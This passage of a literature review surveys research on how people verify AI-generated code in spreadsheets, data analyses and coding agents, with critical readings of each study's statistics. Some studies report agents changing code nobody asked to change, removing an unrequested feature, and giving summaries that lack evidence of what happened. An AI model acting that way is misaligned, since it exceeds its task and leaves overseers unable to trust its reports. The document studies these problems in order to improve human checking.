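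Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, searched YouTube and Twitch for recordings of people working this way and analysed five videos by four people in detail, about eight and a half hours in all. The builders set a small goal, prompted the AI, glanced at the code, accepted or rejected it, tried out the application and based the next prompt on what they saw. One, who was making an animated diagram, noticed that labels overlapped and the canvas was too small. Another tried out a chat application and found that it needed a stop button, which was not in the plan.

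Trying the application helped less with finding the cause of a problem. One developer got a blank screen, opened the browser's developer console to find the error message, and pasted errors like this into the chat for the AI to fix. The developer also realised that the application was trying to connect to the wrong database, and corrected a settings file by hand. A person without programming experience could copy an error message but might not know where to find it.

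A preview can also tempt people to settle for something slightly different from what they wanted. In a video outside the main five, someone building an exchange-rate application asked for historical rates, meaning rates over a range of dates. The AI added a way to pick a single date, which worked, and the builder moved on. When the builder later asked explicitly for a range in another part of the application, the new code still fetched only one date. The builder blamed the earlier decision to accept a single date.

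The four people in the main analysis were experienced programmers, and all of them looked at the code to some extent, though one accepted a large set of changes within two seconds. They were also performing for an audience, and one skipped a test, saying "let's just wing it". Non-programmers would probably notice many of the same visible faults, but we can't tell from the study how many others they would miss.

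### Turning a formula into columns

Interfaces can show non-programmers more when the program works on a table, because the intermediate values are often columns, which spreadsheet users already know how to read. In *Co-audit*, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) use "co-audit" to mean checking AI output with the help of a tool. They point out that a check can end in three ways: the output is right, the output is wrong, or the person realises that they asked for the wrong thing. The missing stop button is an example of the third outcome.

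One technique, grounded abstraction matching, translates the generated code back into short English steps that the user can edit. For the request "calculate average monthly sales", the steps are to create a column called "monthly_sales_avg" and fill it with the sales column divided by 12. Someone who knows that the sales column already holds monthly figures can see that dividing by 12 is wrong without reading any Python. But a description of the code doesn't show what happens when the data contain something unexpected.

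*COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents an Excel add-in that combines the description of the code with actual values. Two of the add-in's developers also worked on LEAP. In the paper's example, an analyst asks for a column of people's initials. According to the description, the code joins the first letters of the first, middle and last names, which sounds right. The result is correct for nine of the eleven people in the table, but the other two have no middle name, and their initials are missing.

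ColDeco helps the analyst find the cause by splitting the calculation into *helper columns*. The first click on "Expand" splits the initials into two parts, the first two letters and the last one. A second click splits the first two letters again. The table then contains every intermediate value:

| Name | First initial | Middle initial | First two joined | Last initial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
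| Christopher Michael Fleming | C | M | CM | F | CMF |
| William Smith | W | EMPTY | EMPTY | S | EMPTY |

The analyst can trace the problem by reading William Smith's row from right to left. The result is missing because the first two letters are missing, and those are missing because the row has no middle initial. The program treats anything joined to a missing value as missing too.

The analyst also has to find William Smith, which would be hard in a sheet with thousands of names. ColDeco helps by grouping rows that the program handled in similar ways. It tags each value according to whether it is missing, empty text, true, or a positive number. If a column contains at most three different pieces of text, such as "small", "medium" and "large", each of those gets its own tag. Rows with the same tags in every column, including the helper columns, form a group. ColDeco then shows one row from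 each group and the group's size. In this example, the two groups have nine and two rows, and the table above shows one row from each.

These tags would probably also single out the blank temperature reading that became a zero, because zero is not a positive number and the other readings are. But the tags don't distinguish a wrong value from a correct one of the same kind. If the sheet included someone whose first name was "Mary Ann" and the analyst wanted both initials, the formula would return only the M. That row would have the same tags as Christopher Fleming's, so it would join the larger group and might never appear in the summary.

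Twenty-four spreadsheet users of varying expertise used ColDeco to check generated programs. They found each feature useful and preferred having them together. They particularly liked the helper columns, but wanted to know more about how the tool chose its summary rows. That seems sensible, because a user who doesn't know the rules might assume that the summary covers everything that could go wrong. Gordon and colleagues warn that people can over-rely on a checking tool as well as on the AI, and suggest that such tools show users which kinds of error they can handle. The participants' preferences don't show how many more faults they found than they would have in ordinary Excel.

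### Following a longer analysis

A data analysis may involve loading several tables, cleaning them, combining them and drawing a chart, which is too much to check with a few helper columns. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 analysts check such analyses in a tool that resembled ChatGPT but had a sidebar for inspecting intermediate values. The analysts looked at both the steps the AI had taken and the data those steps produced. They often switched between an intermediate table and the code that had created it, and made quick sanity checks on the data. People who can't read the code can still look at the tables, but they need some other way to follow the steps.

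Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replace the code with a diagram in *WaitGPT*. They first interviewed eight people who had used ChatGPT's data analysis mode. Seven hardly looked at the code while ChatGPT was writing it. Six inspected it afterwards, at least when the results were important, but seven found it difficult to check. The interviewees said one common fault was that the code did not leave out empty values when calculating an average.

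WaitGPT draws the tables, operations and results as a chain of connected boxes, which grows while the AI writes the code. It also runs the code line by line and updates the boxes with the results. Users can open a box to see the size of a table or the settings of an operation, and can change an operation without asking the AI to rewrite the whole analysis. For the four temperature readings, a correct and a faulty program might look roughly like this:

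```
Correct:  4 rows -> remove blanks -> 3 rows -> average = 14
Faulty:   4 rows -> replace blanks with 0 -> 4 rows -> average = 10.5
```

Someone who has never seen Python can object to replacing blanks with zeros. Even with a vaguer label, such as "clean the data", the number of rows would be a clue, because removing a blank reading should leave three rows.

Twelve people tried WaitGPT and reported that it made errors easier to spot and gave them more confidence in the results.

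Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, measured both in a controlled experiment. They compared three versions of an assistant:

- The chat version listed its assumptions, which users could not edit, and then wrote and ran code for the whole task.
- The step-by-step version worked on one small goal at a time. Before each piece of code, it showed assumptions that the user could edit.
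- The phase-by-phase version dealt with the whole task at once, but let users edit first its assumptions about the data, then its plan, and finally its code.

All three let users inspect intermediate values. Eighteen people each did two tasks with every version, which makes 36 attempts per version. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI would make mistakes, and confirmed that it failed every task in ten trial runs with each version. In one task, for example, it had to find dramas with only one genre and counted "Unknown" as a genre. When participants said they had finished, the experimenter checked the answer and gave a hint if a fault remained:

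| Out of 36 attempts | Chat | Phase by phase | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they had finished, but a fault remained | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Did not solve the task in 15 minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The differences in the first row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61), though they seem to favour the step-by-step version. The second row points the other way, and adding the two rows gives 14, 12 and 12, if no attempt appears in both. Participants nevertheless rated checking as easier with both new versions than with the chat version (p = 0.016 for each, right at the threshold the researchers had set to allow for multiple comparisons). Participants' ratings of how much control they had over the analysis differed more clearly (p = 0.001 for step by step and 0.004 for phase by phase).

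Every participant was proficient in Python, and reading the code was one of their main ways of checking it. One said, "you have to know how to code". Because the experiment tested smaller steps with people who also read the code, it can't show whether the steps could replace reading. But some of the helpful information didn't require programming knowledge. One participant noticed the "Unknown" genre in the phase-by-phase version's summary of the column's values and changed the assumption to exclude it.

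### Spreadsheet agents that pause for inspection

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pista, an AI agent that makes a series of changes to a spreadsheet and stops after each significant one. A panel then explains the change and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can inspect the formula instead of 500 highlighted results. Users can ask about a step or correct it. If the correction affects later steps, Pista creates a new branch and keeps the old one for comparison.

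Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one task with Pista and another with a plain version of the same agent. The plain version made all its changes at once and summarised them. Each task had five scored parts, such as looking up prices on another sheet or removing duplicates.

| | Pista | Plain agent | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of parts completed correctly | 0.53 | 0.50 | not reported |
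| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 | not reported |
| Points made when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 | 0.015 |

Participants also rated Pista as significantly more helpful (p < 0.01). But the difference of 0.03 in the success rate amounts to less than a sixth of one part per task. If we treat the two sets of sessions as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.23 to +0.29, so Pista could have raised or lowered the success rate considerably.

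The count of issues is hard to interpret as a measure of people's judgement. It includes issues that Pista itself pointed out, and the agent may have made more mistakes in some sessions than in others, so people who found more didn't necessarily miss fewer. The longer explanations are better evidence that people understood what the agent had done, but the extra points in them were mostly about procedures and formulas, while people who had used the plain agent talked mainly about its errors.

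Although Pista hardly changed people's results, they may have liked it much more than the plain agent because they were rating other benefits, which may be real. A correction in Pista took an average of 13 words, compared with 28 for a new prompt to the plain agent. Several people had also been reluctant to correct the plain agent because they feared it would redo everything and break the spreadsheet.

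Another possibility is that people who have watched each step check the final result less. One participant trusted Pista more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Someone who used Kazemitabaar and colleagues' step-by-step version also felt less need to check the finished analysis. Checking less at the end saves effort if the earlier checks were good, but it could cancel out their benefit if a fault appears only when the steps are combined. Or perhaps Pista did improve people's judgement and the study was too small to detect it.

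People can prefer an interface that helps them less. Sabouri and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which people relied less on bad AI advice when the interface forced them to think. They still preferred the less demanding versions, although they performed worse with them.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in the agent's work as it happens, because reviewing only the finished spreadsheet would miss errors they caught along the way. Some participants described catching such errors, including one who said the output would have been zero if they had not gone back to look. But the plain agent lacked the explanations and the formula panel as well as the pauses, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Only six of the 16 participants used the formula panel, while 15 used the branches. A fairer comparison would show both groups the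 same information, one during the work and the other only at the end.

A plan mode lets people check what an agent intends to do before it changes anything. The agent asks what the user wants, proposes a plan and waits for approval. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested a plan mode for Excel with 24 spreadsheet users, excluding beginners who did not know formulas. Each person did one task with the plan mode and another with the same agent working immediately. The tasks included making a household budget and choosing a holiday from a table of destinations.

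People explained what they wanted earlier when they used the plan mode. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and only 14% of their requirements came up after they had seen its changes to the spreadsheet, compared with 41% without a plan. They made fewer rounds of corrections (1.4 against 2.2 on average) but took longer (10.4 minutes against 8.8). The finished spreadsheets had similar features, and people were about equally satisfied with them. In a direct comparison of the two modes, they still preferred the plan mode on almost every question, although a tutorial on its extra features may have influenced them.

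These tasks had no single right answer, and the researchers did not measure whether people found errors. A plan is better for checking what the agent intends to do than for checking whether it does it correctly. The researchers limited plans to seven one-sentence steps without technical details, so a step such as "calculate the average temperature" would read the same whether the program left out the blank reading or counted it as zero.

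People also valued controls that they rarely used. Fourteen of the 24 spoke positively about being able to edit or rearrange the plan's steps, but only two changed steps in the plan itself. Six used the option to carry out only part of the plan, which gave them a chance to check intermediate results in the spreadsheet before continuing.

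## How is the work of coding agents inspected?

A programmer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug may get back changes to a dozen files and a message that all the tests pass. By then, the agent has searched the project, edited code, run it, read the error messages and tried again. The programmer may not have seen the program run at all. Much of what they know about its behaviour comes from the agent, which picked the inputs, ran the code and wrote the report.

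An *agent trace* is a record of the steps an agent took while producing code. If an agent had to average the temperature readings from the first example, its trace might look like this:

```
1  read readings.csv
2  write average.py
3  write a test with the readings 10, 20 and 30
4  run the test: 1 passed
5  report that the task is complete
```

A *program trace* records a program's steps and values as it runs. One of the real readings is blank, and the trace would show a zero in its place.

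Someone could understand every step of the agent trace without learning that the program counts a blank as zero. A careful reader might notice that the test contains no blank, but only the program trace shows the zero. An agent trace includes whatever the program printed when the agent ran it, so it can contain parts of a program trace, but only for the inputs the agent tried.

Agent traces are better for explaining why an agent got stuck. *AgentStepper* (2026) presents a tool for stepping through an agent's actions much as a debugger steps through a program. In one test case, an agent fails to build Google's Gson library because a bug in the agent's own software stops it from connecting to the container, the isolated environment where the build should run. Reading Gson's code or watching Gson run would not reveal that bug.

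### What developers check

In early 2025, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers use the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, to work on 33 open issues in projects they already knew (*Sharp Tools*, 2025). The developers could inspect the agent's steps as they happened, a written explanation at the end, and a *diff*, which marks the lines the agent added or removed.

| What the developers did | How often |
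|---|---|
| Followed the agent's steps live | 84% of prompts |
| Read the diff | 67% of responses that changed code |
| Read the explanation | 31% of responses that changed code |
| Tested or debugged by hand | 21 of 33 issues |

After 23% of prompts, developers made only one of the first three checks, watching the agent work. They had good reason to look at diffs, because the agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that had not asked for changes. When a bug affected what appeared on screen, developers found it easier to look at the running program themselves than to send the agent a picture. One developer realized before the agent did that some tests were failing, from how long they were taking.

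The developers were satisfied with the result for 16 issues and abandoned four for reasons unrelated to the agent. Since satisfaction was their own judgement, the study can't show which checks caught the most errors. Most of the developers were also new to Cursor and were thinking aloud for a researcher, so they may have watched the agent more closely than they would at work.

Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 professional developers, with 3 to 25 years' experience, as they used agents on their own tasks. Nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three who were working outside their usual field did not necessarily read the code but closely monitored the agent's decisions and the program's output. The last wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly for explanations.

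Of the 12 people who had agent-written code to check, only two relied on diffs alone. Five tried out the user interface and five worked from the command line, for example by running tests. The three who did not review the code all checked the interface, and one also used a debugger.

People who neither read the code nor know the field are less likely to notice a plausible but wrong result. The link between expertise and reading the code is slightly weaker than Huang and colleagues suggest. They write that all nine careful reviewers were working within their expertise, but their description of the tasks lists one of the nine as working outside it.

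The professionals also limited how much they had to check at once, typically by giving the agent one or two steps per prompt. Two had plans with more than 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time.

### When the agent does the checking

People may check more carefully when researchers are watching. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using chat logs that 899 developers had saved in public projects. The logs contain 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot between September 2024 and March 2026. An AI model sorted the messages by what the developer was trying to do.

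Developers asked the assistant to check something in 3.99% of messages. In 2.74% they wanted it to review code, and in 1.26% to examine a run or its test results. One wrote, "Please run that command in a terminal so you can check the results". Some also asked whether the assistant had finished, or asked it to record its changes in a file, because the session history had become too long to follow.

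Tang and colleagues worry that if developers hand diagnosis, understanding and validation to the same assistant, only that assistant evaluates its work, "with no independent check on its own errors". An agent that misunderstands a request can write the same misunderstanding into its tests. For example, if it overlooks the rule about ties in the two-letter task, it will probably not test a string with a tie.

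The logs suggest that developers still look at what their programs do, though. Developers reported a failure in 24% of messages, six times as often as they asked for a check. Many described something they could only have seen by using the program, such as a table that didn't update until they refreshed the page. The task they most often handed over was finding the cause.

Failure reports cover only the faults that people noticed, and the logs don't reliably record whether anyone read a diff or accepted a change. They also understate how much checking the assistants did, because an assistant can run tests without being asked. The researchers also left out command-line agents such as Claude Code, which do more of their work without direction. The worry about independence applies most to those agents, but the study has no data on how people supervise them.

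### Evidence that an agent collects

Coding agents can supply more evidence than a message that the tests passed. By the end of 2025, Cursor's agent could try out a page in a web browser, and Google's Antigravity gave users screenshots and browser recordings of its agents' work. Cursor also had a debugging mode in which the agent added logging statements, asked the user to reproduce the problem and read the output.

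A recording saves the reviewer from starting the application and finding the right page, but it shows only what the agent tried. A recording of one successful booking on the village hall's page would not show whether two people could book the same hour. No controlled study appears to have tested whether screenshots, recordings or inserted logging help people judge an agent's code more accurately.

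For inserted logging, there is evidence that it helps AI models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCoder*, automated the old method of adding print statements and studying the output. When a generated program fails its tests, their system works as follows:

1. One agent adds print statements near the likely fault, to show important values and the path the program takes.
2. The system runs the program and saves the output.
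3. A second agent uses the output to work out the cause and plan a repair. It also sees a record of earlier failed repairs.
4. A third agent edits the program, and the system runs the tests again.
5. If the program now passes fewer tests than before, the system returns to the best earlier version.

The first agent may add only print statements and may not change the program's logic or create new variables. This rule matters because the output is useful only if the program behaves as it did before. Even a print statement can break that condition. Suppose a Python program for the two-letter task produces its pairs one at a time, and an agent adds the second line here:

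```
pairs = zip(s, s[1:])
print(list(pairs))
for a, b in pairs:
    count the pair
```

The print statement displays all the pairs correctly but also uses them up, so the loop then finds nothing to count. Anyone reading the output would see a fault that the original program did not have. The researchers checked for such changes and found that the program's behaviour stayed the same in more than 99% of cases.

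On BigCodeBench, a large set of Python tasks, the full system using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a program that passed all the tests 89.04% of the time. Without the print statements, the figure fell to 78.51%. Runtime values therefore seem to help an AI find faults. They may help people too, but no people took part in the study. The system was also repairing programs that had already failed a test, and the tests that guided the repairs apparently also decided whether they had succeeded.

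A person who did read the output would depend on the agent's choice of what to print. In the earlier two-letter program, the agent would reveal the tie by printing `counts` but not by printing `best`. One alternative is to record the whole run. Undo (2025), which sells a debugger that lets programmers move backwards through a recorded run, has experimented with giving agents this kind of information. With a full recording, nobody has to guess where to print, but someone still has to choose an input that triggers the fault.

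*Answering Developer Questions with Annotated Agent-Discovered Program Traces* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes Trailblazer, a tool in which an agent looks for program traces that help answer a developer's question about how a program behaves. The tool presents the traces as summaries, guided tours and walkthroughs that the developer can replay.

For the booking page, a developer might ask what happens between pressing "Book" and saving the booking. They can then compare the trace with the agent's explanation. But the agent selects and annotates the traces, so a developer checking for double bookings would have to ask about that case. Trailblazer also works on one version of a program at a time, so it doesn't show how an agent's latest change altered the program's behaviour.

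### Making the agent's steps easier to follow

An agent trace can run to hundreds of lines. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) displays the traces of agents that repair bugs, because the final repair doesn't show how the agent reached it or where it started repeating itself. VibeTrace, the visual display in *From Watching to Steering*, draws each of an agent's actions as a point on a branching path. Points are larger for actions that took longer and red for actions that failed. Users can go back to an earlier point and send the agent in a different direction without losing the work done before that point.

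The test of this display used ten recorded agent traces, with one multiple-choice question about each. Each participant saw five traces in VibeTrace and five as ordinary text logs from OpenCode, the agent VibeTrace runs on.

| | VibeTrace | Text log | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95% | 76% | below 0.01 |
| Time per question | 44.0 seconds | 99.7 seconds | below 0.001 |

With VibeTrace, people answered about one more question in every five correctly, on average, and took less than half as long. These are large differences for a study with only 20 participants. The questions covered what the agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why, but not whether the finished code was right, so the results don't show that VibeTrace helps people validate code better.

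In a separate trial with eight experienced users, one user asked an agent to compare two ways of building a chat interface and present the results as a web page. VibeTrace marked three failed actions in red. The first was harmless, because the agent's later web searches worked. The other two failed because the agent had no tool for writing files, so it could not produce the page. A red point is therefore a good place to look, but it may not matter to the result. The code can also be faulty when every action succeeds, as in the temperature example.

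Before building VibeTrace, its developers interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents. The interviewees questioned whether agents' own summaries were reliable, since the summaries often gave no evidence that what they described had happened. VibeTrace therefore builds its display from recorded actions. But the user with the failed web page opened each of the failed actions and then learned the cause from a summary at the end of the trace.

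*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) tested explanations by asking ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs to identify why coding agents had failed. They used the raw agent trace, the trace with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, or a structured report with a diagram, a stated cause and suggested fixes.

| Causes identified correctly | Raw trace | Chatbot's explanation | Structured report |
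|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Non-technical participants | 18% | 52% | 76% |

Since the structured report names a cause, people could do well by repeating it. An AI model classified the failures for these reports, and it was right on 26 of the 32 that Joshi collected. The published results don't separate the cases where the report was wrong, so they don't show how often people accept a wrong report.

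Participants also knew that every agent had failed. In 18 of the 32 failures, the agent had used up its allowed attempts without making progress, which is hard to mistake for success. Someone validating an agent's work has the harder job of noticing when a run that looks successful has produced the wrong program.

### Seeing what changed across a project

When an agent changes many files, a diff shows every altered line but can make it hard to see which parts of the program are affected. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that draws a map of a program's main parts and the connections between them. After each change by an agent, the tool draws a new map and uses colour to show what the agent added, modified or removed. Users can zoom in from an overview of the whole system to the code itself.

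Twelve people used Rasoi for a week on their own projects. One had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service more robust. The map showed that something had disappeared, and the developer discovered that the agent had removed a warning sound. They responded, "I didn't remove anything". Ordinary testing could easily miss this, because people tend to try the feature they asked for rather than existing ones.

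Another participant asked an agent to split a web app into separate modules. The map showed no new parts, which meant the agent hadn't split the app, and the participant became suspicious before running anything. They then ran the app and found that the agent had also broken it.

Rasoi's map doesn't contain runtime values, so it would not reveal a blank reading that becomes zero. Sahni and colleagues also left out minor parts of each program to keep the map readable, so a map with no unexpected colours can't prove that the agent stayed within its task.

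Ten of the 12 participants said that Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of their code, while only two said it made them trust the agent more. Sahni and colleagues take this to suggest that tools for overseeing agents should help people make their own judgements. That aim is sensible, but the study had no comparison group and did not measure how many unwanted changes people missed. Earlier experiments with live displays found that people can feel more confident without making fewer mistakes. The cases where participants caught a real problem are better evidence that the map can help.

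Eight of the 12 participants agreed that the map was most useful at particular moments, typically after a large change or a failed attempt at debugging, rather than as something to watch all the time.

### Several attempts at the same job

Some tools let people choose between whole attempts by agents. OpenAI's Codex, for example, gained an option in 2025 to produce several versions from one request. This resembles choosing from a list of suggestions, but each version may change different files, and reading four large diffs takes much more work than reading four short functions.

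Developers may use several agents for reasons other than comparing their work. In Huang, Reyna and colleagues' survey of 99 experienced developers, 31 reported using more than one agent. Seventeen mentioned working on tasks in parallel, and ten mentioned combining the abilities of different agents.

VibeTrace lets users compare attempts by showing the original path and the redirected one together. One user disliked the colours and style of a meal-planning app, went back to just before the agent started building it, and told the agent to ask about the design first. The display showed where the two attempts diverged, but the user had to look at the apps to decide which was better.

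For faults that are harder to see than a colour scheme, software could run every attempt on the same inputs and show the user where the results differ, as TiCoder does for single functions. That would be more difficult with whole applications, which may store data or depend on outside services. It would also miss any mistake that all the attempts share. Nobody appears to have tested whether people judge an agent's work more accurately when they can compare several attempts.

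## What do these aids cost in effort and attention?

Validating a suggestion involves deciding what to inspect, supplying inputs, reading long records of what a program or agent did, remembering how several candidates behave, learning to use the display, and switching between prompting, checking and writing. An aid that removes one of these tasks usually leaves others or adds a new one.

| Aid | Work it removes | Work it leaves or adds |
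|---|---|---|
| Print statements | Reading values nobody asked for | Deciding what to print, editing the code and rerunning it |
| Live display | Deciding what to print, and switching between editing and running | Supplying an input, reading many values, learning the display |
| List of suggestions | Writing a new prompt to get an alternative | Remembering how the candidates differ |
| Side-by-side values | Remembering each candidate's values | Working out which candidate is right, if any |
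| Test questions | Thinking of inputs and comparing every candidate | Working out the right answers |
| Display of an agent's steps | Reading a long text log | Learning the display, and checking the program separately |

People have to learn to use a display before they know whether it will help them, whereas most of the other effort recurs with every suggestion. A programmer who checks code all day may soon make up for an hour spent learning, but someone who needs one script a month may never do so. Print statements could therefore remain better for the occasional user, even though each check takes longer.

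### When is a check worth the effort?

People might accept wrong code because they trust the AI too much, or because checking doesn't seem worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, emphasise the second reason, arguing that people weigh the effort of checking, often unconsciously, against what they expect to gain from it. If so, an aid reduces over-reliance only when it makes checking easy enough that people choose to do it.

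Suppose that one suggestion in five is wrong, that a check reveals half of the faults, and that a fault costs an extra hour if it comes to light later:

```
expected gain = chance of a fault x chance of finding it x cost of missing it
              = 0.2 x 0.5 x 60 minutes
              = 6 minutes
```

If checking the code with print statements takes eight minutes, a person who can't read code will do better to accept it unchecked. If a live display cuts the check to one minute, the check becomes worth doing, and they will accept wrong code 10% of the time instead of 20%. If the display only cut the check from eight minutes to seven, they would still do better to skip it. Cutting a five-minute check to one minute would save time but wouldn't reduce over-reliance, because the five-minute check was already worth doing.

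Better models also make checking less worthwhile. If only one suggestion in 50 is wrong, the expected gain falls to 36 seconds, which doesn't justify even the one-minute check. The person will stop looking for faults, though they will accept fewer of them than before.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online studies with a total of 731 people. Participants picked which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so people could check the answer by following the line.

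The highlighted path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. In large mazes, which are hard to solve alone, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong exits. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help in mazes of any size. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

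The written directions described the same path as the highlighted line, so the information had to be easy to check as well as available. A long printout and a live display can also contain the same values but require very different amounts of work. However, spotting a fault in a maze only requires knowing that a path can't go through a wall, whereas a programmer looking at three tied counts has to remember the rule about ties. The maze studies are therefore better evidence about when people will check than about whether they will recognise a fault in code.

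### How much time and attention does checking take?

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked 21 programmers to complete a short task with Copilot, then watch a recording and label what they had been doing at each moment. The programmers spent an average of 22.4% of the session thinking about or verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. Writing new code took 14%, and waiting for suggestions took 4.2%. Running and testing code was a separate category, so validation as a whole took more than 22.4%.

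The programmers often accepted a suggestion before they had properly checked it, either to see it with syntax colouring or to see what Copilot would suggest next. They spent an average of 3.3 seconds checking these suggestions before accepting them, but 15.2 seconds in total when checking afterwards was included, so measuring only the time before they pressed Tab would miss most of this work. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified first.

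Copilot also made people switch between activities, most often alternating between writing new code and verifying a suggestion. People accepted only about 11% of the suggestions that appeared while they were writing a prompt, so most of those were probably interruptions.

The study had no comparison group without Copilot, so it can't show whether the assistant saved time overall. Its percentages are from 2022, when Copilot usually suggested anything from a line to a whole function. People who use coding agents write much less code themselves.

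Extra effort can go with better results. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of 28 people, mostly students, as they checked and repaired Java code from Copilot that contained 12 known bugs. The researchers told half the participants that an AI had written the code. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 did not realise that it had.

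Those who knew fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the others (p = 0.04). They also rated their effort higher (6.4 against 5.6) and kept their eyes fixed on the text for longer (254 seconds per task against 207). Perhaps the label made them expect more faults, so careful checking seemed more worthwhile.

The evidence on effort is weaker than the evidence on bugs. The average effort ratings are consistent with averaging over 33 and 37 task sessions, not over 14 people per group, so the researchers seem to have treated each person's tasks as separate observations. That makes the differences in effort look more certain than they are.

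Participants' eyes often moved back and forth between the code and the comments that served as Copilot's prompts. One called switching between instructions and code "annoying and challenging". An interface that placed each part of a request beside the matching code might reduce this switching. People also ran the program about three times as often as they used the debugger (7.5 versus 2.4 times per task), and the researchers suspect that many did not know the debugger well. If so, the effort of learning the debugger put people off using it.

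Professional engineers have described similar burdens. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a Danish software company that had begun promoting AI tools about a year earlier. Seven of the ten software engineers described a heavier mental load, but only one of the 11 people in other roles, an architect, did. One engineer, who was accountable for the results, therefore checked them "line by line". Another said the work would be "a lot faster" if engineers weren't responsible for the AI's code.

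A live display would probably relieve only part of this load, because an engineer who is responsible for the code needs to understand why it works. The company may be unusual, since it builds systems for public health and taxation, where a fault can have legal consequences. The researchers did not measure how much time people spent checking.

Agents also make people wait, often for several minutes. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who used agents every day. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the agent trace hard to follow and felt they were wasting time. Eleven switched to other work during waits and seven to their phones or social media, which sometimes held their attention longer than they intended.

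Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's that lists decisions the agent has made and lets people explore ideas without interrupting it. In a test, the 16 participants spent less time away from their task when they had Sidecar, and it helped them notice choices they had forgotten to specify. But their mental workload rose. They welcomed the extra thinking about their own project, but they also had to work out how Sidecar's suggestions related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions about work too many steps ahead were harder to interpret.

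### Is some of the effort useful?

In a 2023 talk, Polikarpova argued that tools should reduce the effort of validation, and both LEAP and TiCoder lowered at least some workload ratings. But for people learning to program, some of that work may be worth keeping.

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, argue that beginners who get code too easily can believe they understand it when they don't. The researchers propose adding "friction", meaning something the learner has to do before using the code. They tested seven techniques:

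| What students had to do | What it cost them |
|---|---|
| Retype the code line by line | 1,033 seconds on average, against 596 for a plain version |
| Put scrambled lines in order | 1,055 seconds |
| Find and fix errors that the AI had inserted | Frustration of 72.7, against 46.7 for the plain version |
| Write the code from an outline in ordinary language | Physical demand of 60.0, against 36.4 |
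| Answer questions about parts of the code | Some questions about obvious lines |
| Choose what the next step should do before seeing its code | 914 seconds, and some guessing at the AI's approach |
| Step through a run and predict the values of variables | Many steps that they could not skip |

The 82 students came from a data structures course, and each used one technique or the plain version, which showed the code with an explanation. They then wrote two similar programs without AI. Students who had used the plain version scored 31.5 on average, compared with 58.3 for those who had chosen each next step and 54.1 for each of the other two groups, who had ordered lines or predicted values.

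None of these improvements was statistically significant. Each group had only ten or eleven students, and their scores varied widely, so even the 27-point difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.058, before any correction for testing seven techniques).

In a second experiment, 42 students used revised versions of two techniques as well as the plain version. They now had to explain the next step in their own words, or predict values and explain the code:

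| | Plain version | Explaining the next step | Predicting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 471 seconds | 857 seconds | 1,251 seconds |
| Workload | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |
| Score on later tasks without AI | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |

The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.15), and the technique with the best average in the first experiment had the worst in the second. Kazemitabaar and colleagues still favour that technique because students' confidence after using it was correlated with their later scores (0.26, p = 0.017). But the correlations for the other two versions were only slightly lower, at 0.16 and 0.15. The p-value also fits 84 observations, or two per student, whereas the same correlation among 42 students would have a p of about 0.10. The techniques clearly took more time, but the experiments did not establish that students learned more.

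They also reveal little about validation, because the AI's solutions were always correct, apart from the errors inserted for one technique. Predicting values makes a person follow the program closely, but it doesn't require judging whether the program is right. In the two-letter example, a student could correctly predict that `best` will end up as ct and still forget that the answer should be ag. A better exercise for validation might be to write down the desired answer before seeing the program's output.

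Friction can also increase under-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, forcing people to think made them follow less of the correct advice too.

### Does a cheap check replace careful reading?

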